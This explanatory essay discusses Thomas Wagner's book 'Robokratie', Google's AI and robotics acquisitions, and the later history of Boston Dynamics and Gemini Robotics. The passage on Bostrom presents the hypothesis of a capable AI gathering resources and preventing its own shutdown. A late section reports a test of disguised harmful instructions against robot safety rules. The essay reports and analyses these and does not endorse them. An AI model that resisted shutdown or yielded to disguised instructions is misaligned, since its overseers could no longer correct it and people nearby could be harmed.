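# Thomas Wagner on Google's AI and robotics ambitions in "Robokratie"

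## What is "Robokratie", and what was Google doing when it appeared?

*Robokratie* is a 2015 book by the German cultural sociologist Thomas Wagner about the belief, common in Californian technology companies, that machines will outdo human beings and perhaps replace them. PapyRossa, a Cologne publisher, released it in German as *Robokratie: Google, das Silicon Valley und der Mensch als Auslaufmodell*, roughly "Robocracy: Google, Silicon Valley and the human being as a model being phased out". Wagner uses "Robokratie", meaning rule by robots, as the name of an ideology that, in his view, helps today's elites keep their position.

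Wagner was born in 1967 and holds a doctorate. KHM's *lecture: Thomas Wagner – Robokratie* (2019), which announces a talk at the Academy of Media Arts Cologne, identifies him as literary editor of *junge Welt*, a left-wing Berlin daily. LUXEMBURG's *Thomas Wagner*, an author page from a socialist journal, describes him as a freelance writer who also taught creative writing and literacy to children and to adults with mental disabilities. His other political books include *Die Mitmachfalle* ("The Participation Trap"), on citizen participation as an instrument of power. With Jan Rehmann he wrote an introduction to the dispute over the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's attack on the tax state.

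*Robokratie* found at least some readers outside left-wing politics. It was one of three recent books about technology and democracy that Hesse (2020) mainly relied on in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*, an article for the computing journal *Informatik Spektrum*.

### Transhumanism and the Singularity

The thinking Wagner writes about draws on two ideas much older than Google. The first is transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. In *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung*, a report for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, Kehl and Coenen (2016) trace it to the physicist John D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined rebuilding the human body with machinery.

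The Singularity is the predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes unforeseeable. The mathematician Irving John Good set out the reasoning behind it in the 1960s. If people built a machine that beat them at every intellectual task, it could also design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual task. The better machine could do the same, and human engineers would no longer be involved. The argument works only if each new machine is able to design a better one, which Good's starting assumption doesn't guarantee.

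Ray Kurzweil, an American entrepreneur and author, combined the two ideas and popularized them. Markus Jansen's *Der Google-Mensch* (2014), a hostile but well-referenced essay in a German magazine on genetics and ethics, sets out the doctrine from Kurzweil's own books. Kurzweil regards DNA as stored software and evolution as the rather inefficient programmer that wrote it, so he thinks engineers should correct its mistakes. Later, he expects them to scan brains and save minds as files, and the species to merge completely with the technology it made. His Singularity is therefore broader than Good's, because it involves genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as well as AI, and people escape illness and death.

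Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012. Silicon UK described him as a director working on machine learning, and Jansen says his task was to improve speech recognition and other forms of AI. Google already had a link with Kurzweil. In 2008, he and Peter H. Diamandis had founded Singularity University at the NASA Research Park in California, with Google among the founding companies and funders. Despite its name, it was a mixture of think tank, development laboratory and networking venue, aimed mostly at business executives.

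Jansen goes much further and calls transhumanist visions Google's main driving force since its earliest days. The evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of remarks by the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, that Jansen takes from a book by Nicholas Carr. In 2000 Page called artificial intelligence the ultimate version of Google. In 2007 he guessed that human DNA would compress to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system, and concluded that intelligence was probably a matter of total computing capacity. Brin saw a great advantage in connecting the world's knowledge directly to the brain, which does sound transhumanist. None of the quotations mentions living forever, and they mostly show that the founders wanted AI early and expected it to come from more computing.

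Kehl and Coenen found that the visions largely repeated speculation from decades before, but that leading figures of the computer and internet industry were now shaping the debate themselves and putting more money into it.

### Ten million YouTube frames

Google soon ran an experiment related to Page's hunch about computing capacity. In 2011 a team at Google X, the company's lab for long-shot projects, began work on large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. With colleagues at Stanford University, the team investigated whether such a network could learn to pick out faces without labels showing which pictures contained one.

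The standard method at the time was to train a program on tens of thousands of pictures that people had labelled as "car" or "motorcycle". In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Google's own account of the project, Dean and Ng (2012) explained that labelling takes a lot of work and that few labelled pictures exist. Unlabelled pictures, however, were available in almost any quantity.

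Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, as a 200-by-200-pixel colour image. Their network was an autoencoder, which converts an image into an internal code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training reduced the sum of the error in the rebuilt image and a penalty on activity in groups of units. The penalty pushed the network to describe each image with only a few groups active. Neither quantity refers to faces, so if a face detector appeared, it would be because representing faces in the code is useful when so many videos show people.

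The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable connections, compared with around 10 million in other large networks in the literature. Because it was too big to train in the ordinary way, the team split each copy of the network across 169 machines, ran five copies on different portions of the images, and had the copies exchange their corrections through central servers. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

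The researchers then used 37,000 other images, 13,026 of them faces, to test how well each single unit separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, while a program that always answered "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time. Jansen reports the result as 80% accuracy in recognising faces and leaves out this baseline, which makes the machine sound considerably better than it was.

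The comparisons are more persuasive than the headline figure. The best simple filter, chosen from 100,000 candidates, reached 74%, and the best unit in a one-layer network reached 71%, so depth helped. The researchers also used a conventional face detector to remove images containing faces from the training set, then trained the network again. The best unit then reached only 72.5%. Since the network's design had not changed, this links the skill to the faces in the YouTube frames. Other units responded to cats (74.8%) and to human bodies (76.7%), against the same baseline of 64.8%. The team still needed labelled test images to find out which unit was the face detector.

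The cats made the project famous, but the story has been embellished in retelling. *Brain*, X's page about the project, describes the team feeding the network thumbnails of cats. According to the original paper, the frames were random, so the cat detector emerged from whatever people had happened to upload.

In a last experiment, Le and colleagues trained the network further on labelled pictures from ImageNet, a large research collection, and had it sort images into some 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and less than 0.005% for random guessing. Dean and Ng credited the improvement to the vast supply of unlabelled data on the web, but in the paper's own control, the same network scored 13.6% with no unlabelled training. About two thirds of the gain over the earlier record therefore came from the bigger network and the computing needed to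 train it.

Few organisations could have run this experiment in 2012. Google had the pictures because it owned YouTube, it had the data centres, and its engineers had written the software that let a thousand machines train one network. The team moved from X into Google proper in late 2012, and X lists Google Translate, speech recognition on Android phones, photo search and YouTube's video recommendations among the products that came to use the team's technology.

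### The robot companies

Google bought several robotics companies in 2013. Andy Rubin, who had created the Android phone system, ran the new robotics division. Robohub's *Google buys up robotics companies from DRC* (2013) listed seven purchases in early December. Schaft had built a humanoid robot in Japan, Meka and Redwood Robotics worked on robot arms, and Holomni made high-tech wheels. Industrial Perception produced three-dimensional vision systems, according to The Conversation's *Rise of the Google machines*. Bot & Dolly and Autofuss had worked on the special effects for the film *Gravity*.

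The eighth was Boston Dynamics, which drew most of the attention. Marc Raibert, a former MIT researcher, had founded the company in 1992, and its walking machines were already famous on the internet. BigDog, a four-legged carrier about three feet long, could climb 35-degree slopes and cross snow and mud. Atlas was a six-foot humanoid. Oreskovic (2013) reported the sale for Reuters but could not learn the price.

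Boston Dynamics' funding came largely from military research. Its clients included the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had helped to pay for BigDog as a possible pack mule for soldiers. Search Engine Journal, citing the US government's spending database, put the company's Defense Department contracts since 2000 at nearly $140 million. One contract then under way, worth $10.8 million, was for Atlas robots to compete in a DARPA disaster-relief contest. According to ITPro's *Google acquires veteran robotics firm Boston Dynamics*, which relayed reporting by the *New York Times*, Google would honour such agreements, but a spokesperson said that it did not intend to become a military contractor itself. Austin and Luckerson, in the *Fortune* article discussed below, noted that the machines' uses so far seemed to centre on helping people.

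Google's reasons for buying eight robot companies are less clear, because it mostly declined to explain them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires Boston Dynamics. Robot zoo to follow?* reported signs of an interest in factory and delivery work, and noted that Boston Dynamics had no commercial products yet. eWeek relayed a report that the robotics division, unlike Google X, was supposed to sell products fairly soon. Aaron Edsinger, a Meka co-founder who had become a robotics director at Google, spoke to MIT News in *Rise of the compliant machines* about Redwood's ambition to bring manufacturing back to the United States. More than a year after the purchases, Austin and Luckerson (2015) still had no announced plan to report in *5 things you need to know about the coolest company Google owns*. Rubin had said in October 2014 that he was leaving.

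### Nest and DeepMind

In January 2014 Google announced two more acquisitions. It was to pay $3.2 billion for Nest Labs, which made internet-connected home devices, including a thermostat that inferred when people came and went from how they used it. That was several times what Google was ready to pay for the other company, which worked on artificial intelligence.

DeepMind, a London company founded by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, was much cheaper. Google confirmed the purchase but refused to discuss terms, so nobody outside the deal knew the exact price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) traced the lower figure to the news site Re/code, which gave no source, and City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave the same number in pounds, which would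 have been well over $600 million.

For this, Google got a company with about 50 employees and no product on the market. DeepMind had a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from experience, without instructions for any particular game. The technology news site The Information reported that the deal included an ethics board to oversee how Google used DeepMind's work. Hassabis's team stayed in London and reported to Jeff Dean, one of the researchers behind the YouTube experiment.

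Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, expected AI to bring Google better search results and more relevant advertising. He connected both to the data Google already held on people's search histories, phone locations and purchases made through its products. Learning programs could use these records to guess what a person wanted next. Kopytoff also saw that a program might wrongly infer that someone was seriously ill, or infer it correctly and then reveal it by showing drug suggestions to whoever borrowed the computer. Analysts he interviewed doubted that anyone would ever be able to trace a profit to AI in particular, and saw it as a way for Google to keep its lead over Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook.

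### Calico, the car, Glass and Alphabet

Calico, short for California Life Company, comes closest to the transhumanist programme. Google announced it in September 2013 as a company to help people live longer and healthier lives, led by Art Levinson, the former head of the biotechnology firm Genentech and chairman of Apple. Jansen understood the plan as using Google's search technology and stores of data to add years or decades to the human lifespan. Three months after the announcement, eWeek noted that neither the precise goal nor the method was public. Calico's work looked more conventional in September 2014, when it agreed with the drug company AbbVie to develop treatments for diseases of old age, a more modest aim than abolishing death. Each company would put in up to $250 million at first.

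Google X's two publicly visible projects were a car that drove itself using sensors and cameras, and Google Glass, a pair of spectacles that displayed digital information in the wearer's view. Jansen saw Glass as a first merger of human, machine and database. Kopytoff worried that wearers might one day use facial recognition to identify every passer-by and call up details about them, and predicted intense public opposition if Google allowed it. Google stopped selling the first version in January 2015.

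By then Google also owned walking robots, a longevity laboratory and a thermostat maker, and investors had trouble seeing what each of them cost. On 10 August 2015 Page announced a new parent company, Alphabet, and the change took effect that October. Calico, Nest and X became separate businesses under Alphabet, with Page as its chief executive. Sundar Pichai took over a smaller Google, which kept Search, YouTube, Android and the advertising business that paid for nearly everything else.

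## How does Wagner get from Google's projects to a threat to democracy?

Wagner's argument has five steps. Google's near-monopoly brings in money and data. The company uses both to pursue artificial intelligence, robots and longer life. Belief in the Singularity makes the results look inevitable. Decisions then pass from politics to owners and engineers. Finally, citizens give up their claim to a say.

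The later steps have stronger evidence than the earlier ones. Hesse cites the book with page numbers, as does Eichberg (2017) in *Singularity is near*, a review essay in *Dansk Sociologi*. Both focus on the belief and its politics. Neither reports anything Wagner says about Boston Dynamics, DeepMind, Google X or Calico, so applying the second step to those projects is an inference.

### Money behind the belief

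Wagner linked monopoly power to the ideology in the abstract of a conference talk, "Phase out model Homo Sapiens". Eichberg suggests how the link might work. Owners of capital put millions and billions into risky ventures and Singularity institutions. Without that money, he thinks, the belief would have stayed as marginal as Scientology. He describes monopoly firms such as Google combining with a culture of gambling.

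Other writers noticed the same growth. According to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Transhumanism* (2022), the movement gained reach and power alongside Silicon Valley. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, thought in 2016 that transhumanism needed watching mainly because Google was paying one of the movement's protagonists so well. Vaccari (2020), in *Por que no soy transhumanista*, divides transhumanism's history into two phases. In the first, philosophers tried to defend it and failed. In the second, it merged with Silicon Valley's talk of entrepreneurship and became established in technology companies. If Vaccari is right, transhumanism spread because it had rich patrons, which fits Wagner's argument.

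Eichberg's own essay poses a difficulty for this step. After the Russian revolution of 1917, the "god-builders", including the writer Maxim Gorky and the education commissar Anatoly Lunacharsky, combined faith in science with religious hopes. Laboratories of the proletarian culture movement experimented with electricity and genetics to develop "the new human being". In 1923 Aleksei Gastev promised that victory would come as an almighty machine. No private monopoly paid for any of this. Monopoly profits may explain why such hopes flourished in California around 2010, but people can evidently hold them and build laboratories for them without those profits.

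Data is the least developed part of the first step. Hesse writes at length about personal data as the treasure of the computer age and about users who become accomplices in their own surveillance, but he takes these ideas from Harald Welzer's *Die smarte Diktatur* (2016), not from Wagner.

### A future nobody can vote on

*Robokratie* opens with a 2013 lecture at the London School of Economics by the sociologist Anthony Giddens, a former adviser to Tony Blair (pp. 7–8). Giddens surprised some listeners by taking seriously the idea that technology was about to change human nature. He had reservations, but Eichberg complains that he offered no worked-out criticism. When someone asked afterwards what he would recommend to leading English politicians, Giddens replied that they had very little room for manoeuvre.

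Giddens's answer is the best evidence in either account that belief leads to political resignation. He didn't work for Google or stand to gain from its robots, and he knew how governments operate. But it was one answer after one lecture, and there are plenty of other reasons to think politicians have little room for manoeuvre.

The sense of inevitability comes largely from extrapolating past growth. Kurzweil observes that computing power has doubled at regular intervals and projects that it will keep doing so. Hesse puts the doubling time at 18 to 20 months and estimates that the same space holds about 2<sup>30</sup> (over a billion) times as much data as in 1965. After thirty doublings, almost any forecast seems possible. In Eichberg's view, believers treat such growth as a mathematical guarantee that their desired end state will arrive.

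But the curve doesn't show that politics is powerless. Chips improved because companies kept paying for better ones, and governments can tax, subsidise or restrict that spending. The curve also measures only how much a machine can store or calculate, not who will own it or what they may do with it.

Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to history. In a passage Jansen quotes, he argues that the more powerful technology always wins, as when *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals and when Europeans met the peoples of America. Wagner devotes ten pages (pp. 125–34) to a similar argument by the historian Ian Morris. In Eichberg's hostile summary, Morris holds that centuries of colonial war ultimately benefited humanity's peace, security and welfare, and that robot warfare is the high point of this progress. Anyone who accepts such a law can regard the losers' fate as necessary for progress, and has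 little reason to ask them what they want.

Wagner also treats the belief as close to a religion, one whose goal is to turn humans into gods through technology (p. 38). According to Hesse, he draws here on the critics Richard Barbrook, a British sociologist who considers the faith in technical progress religious in character, and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who sees a new religion founded on the desire for immortality (pp. 40–41). Hoff reports that Joichi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, likewise said later that a type of Silicon Valley megacorporation was driving the agenda and marketing itself as a "new religion".

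The comparison with religion helps explain the fervour, but such a belief can still be true. Eichberg goes further, saying that a Singularity which is always "near" is, like God, beyond empirical research. That is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who predicted it for 2045.

### From parliament to the engineers

Wagner writes that people on both the right and the left in Silicon Valley welcomed technology they expected to give individuals more power and freedom and radically reduce the power of the state (p. 28). Hesse describes this as a near-consensus between libertarians and leading technology firms that computers, data and AI are better tools than politics for improving the world. The clearest example is PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who supported research into life extension and a project to build artificial islands outside the territory of any state (p. 64).

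Someone can want a weaker state without wanting engineers to rule, and a consistent libertarian would object to rule by either. Wagner must therefore also assume that the power a state gives up will go to whoever owns the systems people depend on. This is plausible for a company that runs the main search engine and the operating system on most phones, but much less obvious for a maker of walking robots with no commercial product.

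Wagner also looks at how the future owners learn their politics. He calls Singularity University, which Google helped to fund, the *Kaderschmiede* of Silicon Valley (p. 83), a German word for a school that trains a loyal elite. According to Hesse, it charged $30,000 for a ten-week course with lectures by Kurzweil, Diamandis and Larry Page. Eichberg adds that the study of human beings there had been reduced to business advice for start-ups. Students who went on to run companies would thus have learned to treat social problems as engineering tasks, without studying much history or sociology. But ten weeks is a short time in which to form a ruling class, and some students presumably wanted contacts more than doctrine.

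Eichberg also cites Wagner's account of a political proposal that a Google software engineer made in 2014 (p. 143). It involved Eric Schmidt, then the company's chairman, and Eichberg counts it as part of an anti-democratic strategy. The proposal shows that at least one Google employee supported such ideas, but not that Schmidt or the company did.

In the chapter on military robots, "Murdering more intelligently" (pp. 103–24), Wagner describes the military and its suppliers working in parallel with the Singularity movement on robot vehicles, drones and weapon systems with more "decision autonomy". He also quotes Schmidt here (p. 119). Kurzweil predicted more precise missions with fewer casualties. Eichberg answers that a supposedly precise mission against Libya in 2011 led to chaos that nobody had since brought under control.

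The chapter matters to the argument about democracy because killing is among the gravest decisions a state makes, and in a democracy someone has to answer for it. A weapon that selects its own targets makes it harder to determine who is responsible. The chapter is weaker as evidence about Google, because the company had said it had no ambition to become a military contractor.

### Self-surrender

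Wagner writes that the real danger is "die Selbstaufgabe des Menschen", the self-surrender of human beings (p. 28). Despite the book's title, he does not expect robots to seize power. Eichberg explains this in terms of power, arguing that only people, never machines, subjugate other people. In his view, the dream of immortality belongs to an economic and technological elite that wants something for itself, not to the homeless on New York's streets.

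Part of Wagner's explanation of how people would come to surrender concerns Big Data and "social physics" (pp. 145–49 and 166), the attempt to find laws of human behaviour by analysing masses of recorded data. As Eichberg reports the argument, these methods help to remove the living person from what counts as evidence, leaving statistics, systems and models. The political consequence is easy to infer, although he doesn't state it outright. If officials believe that a model already shows what people want, they have less reason to ask them, and they start to see an election as a slow and expensive survey.

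This is perhaps the most original part of the argument and the hardest to test. People hand many small choices to software without giving up their claim to a say in politics. A driver who follows a phone's route may still have strong opinions about road taxes. Wagner's argument requires that the habit spread to large choices or that institutions stop listening to people. Neither Hesse nor Eichberg cites a case from the book in which either happened.

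Hesse builds his own scenario from the sentence about self-surrender. Since nobody could say how to detect the Singularity, it would begin when someone proclaimed it. Superintelligent machines would become the new gods, with Kurzweil, Diamandis, Thiel and Nick Bostrom as their prophets. Elections might continue, as they do in Iran, but the machines would make the final decisions and the prophets would speak for them. The story is rather lurid, but Hesse has a good point that people who obey a machine because they think it is superior will obey it even if it isn't. The gods and prophets are Hesse's invention, and Wagner's warning does not depend on them.

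Eichberg also adds his own criticism of the idea that all knowledge is data. He argues that much of human knowledge consists of questions, which are creative play with connections and contradictions, so a computer that gathers and calculates better than human memory would surpass only part of what people know. Transhumanists would reject this distinction because, according to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they think the mind itself can be reduced to information. Eichberg largely asserts that they are wrong and gives no reason why a machine could not learn to ask questions.

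### The quarrel with Bostrom

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom came to AI as a transhumanist, although the warnings that made him famous make him look like an ally for Wagner. Vaccari credits him with the most extensive philosophical defence of transhumanism, in the 1990s. Transhumanists also acknowledged danger. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom retells the myth of Daedalus, whose inventions extend human powers and whose son dies after ignoring a warning.

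In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom still held that machines could far surpass people, but argued that the result might be catastrophic. Eichberg calls this a kind of inverted Singularity belief. Wagner, more harshly, speaks of a citation cartel, a circle of writers who build up one another's authority by quoting one another. He also quotes Elon Musk's warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (p. 17), so he knew that alarm could come from inside the industry.

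Wagner seems to group the prophets and alarmists together for a political reason. Both focus on a future machine, whether as saviour or destroyer, and so draw attention away from today's companies and their owners. Both also give a special role to the few people who claim to understand such machines. Giddens invited Bostrom to speak at the House of Lords in 2014, which at least shows that the warnings had reached people close to power.

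Bostrom's argument deserves a better answer than that, because it doesn't rest on faith in an approaching paradise. He argues that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, including a foolish one. Whatever its goal, a capable machine would have reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. If its designers described the goal badly, it could do enormous harm without any malice. The argument concerns what would follow if people built such a machine, and it doesn't depend on predicting when that might happen.

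Friends who quote one another can still be right about this. Bostrom also argued that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and he worried that developers would race each other and neglect safety. That concern is quite close to Wagner's, since those developers would be companies and states. They differ over which danger deserves attention first. Wagner can reasonably say that owners already exercise power while superintelligence was still a prospect in 2015, but it doesn't follow that the prospect was imaginary.

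### Faith or profit

Jansen published his essay on Google a year before *Robokratie*. Both writers connect transhumanism with the power of a small elite, and both think Google gives transhumanist ideas a reach they would otherwise lack. But Jansen's diagnosis is psychological, while Wagner's is political. Jansen sees in transhumanism a hatred of the human species and a wish for self-extinction. Wagner's idea of self-surrender is different, because people can give up their political say and still want to live.

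Jansen also makes a different prediction. He expects a "soft" eugenics in which a technologically and genetically improved minority keeps everyone else in check. He cites as evidence companies in which Google's investment arm held stakes: Foundation Medicine, which offered cancer care based on genome analysis; DNAnexus, which stored and analysed DNA sequences; and 23andMe, which analysed customers' genomes. But reading genomes is a long way from redesigning them. The price of a 23andMe test had also fallen to $99 by then, which fits badly with his claim that only a rich minority will be able to afford the new technology.

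Jansen also contradicts himself. He calls transhumanist visions Google's main driving force, but near the end he says that companies like Google are pursuing above all solid economic interests in the form of Big Data. If the second statement is true, the first is hard to defend. Speech recognition makes phones more useful, better AI improves advertising, warehouses might buy robots, and any drug against the diseases of old age would find customers. Google could have made all these investments even if nobody on its staff believed in the Singularity. In a newer German debate, Kremers (2026) raises a related objection in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, arguing that grouping together different technology ideologies does not explain why the tech elite is moving to the right.

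Wagner has a good reply, because an ideology can protect an elite even if those who benefit from it think only of profit. An executive who invests for money still gains if the public believes that nobody could have stopped the result. Someone can also believe in the ideology and seek profit at the same time. In November 2026 the sociologist Christoph Deutschmann asked, in Soziopolis' *Unsterblichkeit*, whether immortality was the capital market's new hype.

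But this reply weakens the case for refuting Kurzweil. If the belief only justifies investments that Google would have made anyway, refuting him would not stop Google from building robots. It might make legislators more willing to regulate them, but to show that, Wagner would need more cases like Giddens's answer, in which someone with political influence cites the coming technology as a reason for doing little.

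It is also unclear who spoke for Google. Kurzweil was one director among many, and the engineer of 2014 had no authority to propose anything on the company's behalf. Outsiders still tended to treat the company's projects as expressions of a doctrine. Telepolis' *The Age of Transhumanist Politics Has Begun*, an interview with the political analyst Roland Benedikter, counted the start of Google's project "Ending death" among the milestones of 2014. If this meant Calico, the name overstated the aims of a fairly conventional drug venture.

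Wagner could reply that the sympathy reached the top of the company. Page lectured at Singularity University, and Jansen notes that Schmidt and Jared Cohen, the head of the Google Ideas unit, called one of Kurzweil's books pioneering. More extreme views were not confined to a few eccentrics either. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes Lanier, one of Wagner's own sources, as saying that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. It is therefore reasonable to speak of a climate of opinion. But showing that this climate determined what Google bought would require a purchase that made no commercial sense without it, and neither Hesse nor Eichberg identifies one in the book.

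### Data democracy

Wagner followed *Robokratie* in 2017 with *Das Netz in unsere Hand*, roughly "The Net into Our Hands", also published by PapyRossa. Its subtitle describes a path from digital capitalism to data democracy. *Was ist digitaler Kapitalismus?* (2017), a review in the online journal *Soziopolis*, discusses Wagner's 2017 book together with Philipp Staab's book on the false promises of growth in digital capitalism.

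The title fits the earlier diagnosis. If the danger is that people give up their claim to decide, they need to assert it, and the data that companies hold is an obvious place to begin. Hesse's proposals are more conventional. He wants schools to teach critical thinking about digital media, and governments to tax international companies properly and, where necessary, break up monopolies that are incompatible with democracy. Breaking up a monopoly would still leave the smaller companies in charge of their users' data, whereas "data democracy" suggests that the public should have a say over it. Wagner already warned in *Die Mitmachfalle* that citizen participation can serve those in power, so by his own standard an online consultation run by Google would hardly be enough.

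## What became of Google's robots, DeepMind and Calico?

By the end of 2018 Alphabet had sold Boston Dynamics and decided to close Schaft, the two companies that built walking robots for Google. Google later returned to humanoids through DeepMind and now supplies software for robots that other companies build.

### The walking robots

Alphabet was trying to sell Boston Dynamics by March 2016, little more than two years after Google bought it. *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company* (Vanian, 2016) relays Bloomberg's account of the reasons. Executives didn't expect a marketable product within the next few years, and Boston Dynamics had trouble working with Google's other robot teams in California and Tokyo. Executives also worried about Google's image. A spokesperson had noted in an internal email that people were starting to call the robots terrifying and ready to take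 human jobs. If Bloomberg was right, public alarm gave Alphabet one more reason to sell, which fits poorly with Wagner's picture of people giving up their say.

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed in June 2017 to buy both Boston Dynamics and Schaft on undisclosed terms, according to Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). Boston Dynamics' losses under SoftBank make Alphabet's impatience easy to understand. SoftBank Group's *Sale of Shares in Subsidiary Boston Dynamics, Inc* (2020) lists sales of $1 million and a loss of $63 million for the year to March 2019, and sales of $2 million and a loss of $103 million for the next year. Both years ended before the company's first commercial product, the four-legged robot Spot, went on sale in June 2020.

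The South Korean carmaker Hyundai agreed in December 2020 to take control of Boston Dynamics in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. According to SoftBank Group's *Hyundai Motor Group Completes Acquisition of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank* (2021), Hyundai then held 80% and SoftBank kept 20%. By July 2026 SoftBank's share was down to 9.65%, and Hyundai announced that it would buy that too. Nam's *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026) connected the purchase with preparations for a stock market listing.

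Reuters' *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million* took the price from a Korean newspaper. At that price, the whole company would be worth about $3.4 billion, three times its value in 2020. But SoftBank was exercising a right to sell from the earlier deal, so the price may reflect the contract more than what a new buyer would pay.

Schaft's founders turned to Google because they couldn't find investors in Japan, and its robot beat the other entrants in DARPA's disaster-relief contest in 2013. The sale of Schaft to SoftBank later fell through. RoboticsTomorrow's *Google parent to pull plug on bipedal robot development* (2018) reports that one or more employees refused to join SoftBank, while Alphabet said only that SoftBank had decided not to go ahead. Alphabet confirmed in November 2018 that it would wind Schaft down. VentureBeat wrote that the trouble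 was certainly not technical. MIT Technology Review suggested that Alphabet might now concentrate on more practical work with conventional robot arms.

In 2019 X presented Everyday Robots, a project to build a wheeled, one-armed robot that would learn ordinary chores. More than a hundred of these robots wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Alphabet closed the project in early 2023, during a round of about 12,000 job cuts, but it had produced useful data. Over 17 months, Google researchers had used 13 of the robots to record some 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot through a task.

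### From camera images to movement

RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, used those demonstrations. It started as a vision-language model, a program trained on pictures and text from the web that takes an image and a question and writes an answer piece by piece. The researchers trained it further on the robot recordings, with each movement written as eight whole numbers. Three numbers shifted the robot's hand, three turned it, one set the gripper and one marked whether the task was over. To express a movement as text, the researchers divided each continuous range, such as how far the hand could move left or right, into 256 intervals and numbered them.

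When RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction to pick up a can, it produced eight numbers instead of a sentence. The robot carried out the corresponding movement, the camera took another picture, and the cycle began again. Since the model already connected words with pictures, it could follow some instructions that no demonstration covered. When someone asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor. Training on web data did not give it new physical skills, though, and its movements were still variations on those in the demonstrations.

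Programs of this kind are now called vision-language-action models. In March 2025 Google released the first to carry the name Gemini Robotics, after training it on thousands of hours of demonstrations. A large model in a data centre interpreted the scene, and a smaller program on the robot turned the result into a burst of motor commands. Each cycle took about a quarter of a second, but each burst contained several movements, so the robot could receive 50 commands a second. The version that Google DeepMind (2025) released that September also generated intermediate reasoning before moving and could apply skills learned on one robot body to another.

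Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, described a further division of labour, in which a separate "embodied reasoning" model monitors the room, breaks an instruction into steps, passes them to the model that controls movement, and checks whether each has worked. In one demonstration, Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik, was told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, took the can, stepped over to the shelves and put the can in the bin. Earlier versions of Gemini Robotics had controlled only a humanoid's upper body. A smaller model, meant to run on the robot itself, typically needed fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed machine. Parada acknowledged that the robots still had to get faster.

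She thanked Boston Dynamics among her partners. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics (2026) had announced that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models into its new Atlas humanoid, starting with tasks in the car industry. The company had decided only in 2024 to sell a humanoid, after advances in AI made robots much quicker to train. This partly defends Alphabet's decision to sell Boston Dynamics, which in 2016 had an impressive robot but no affordable way to teach it a job. Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future* names Hyundai's new car plant in Georgia as the site of Atlas's first industrial deployments.

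Google has returned to robotics roughly as it entered the phone business, by supplying software for other manufacturers' devices. If the approach works, Google's software could run on many more robots than the company ever owned.

### The Mercedes-Benz test

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November, along with a test on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, had begun bringing its Apollo humanoids into the carmaker's plants in March 2024, according to NASA, which had worked with Apptronik on earlier robots.

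Apollo 2 had to take loose metal brackets from a bin and place them in containers in the order the line needed them. The reasoning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) described the project as a proof of concept.

Sorting brackets by hand is real factory work, and loose parts are hard for a robot because they lie differently every time. But the 96% is difficult to interpret. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the tasks took or how fast the line was running. The figure's meaning also depends on what counted as a success. A rate of 96% would be far better for whole containers than for single brackets, because at 96% per bracket a container of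 ten would come out entirely right only about two times in three (0.96<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.66), assuming mistakes are independent of one another.

Google tested the model in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the task type, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 凤凰网 also reported a test of whether harmful instructions disguised as normal requests could get past a robot's safety rules. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that Google offers to robot developers, resisted 99.5% of these instructions, compared with 82% for the July reasoning model. That result does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

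### DeepMind

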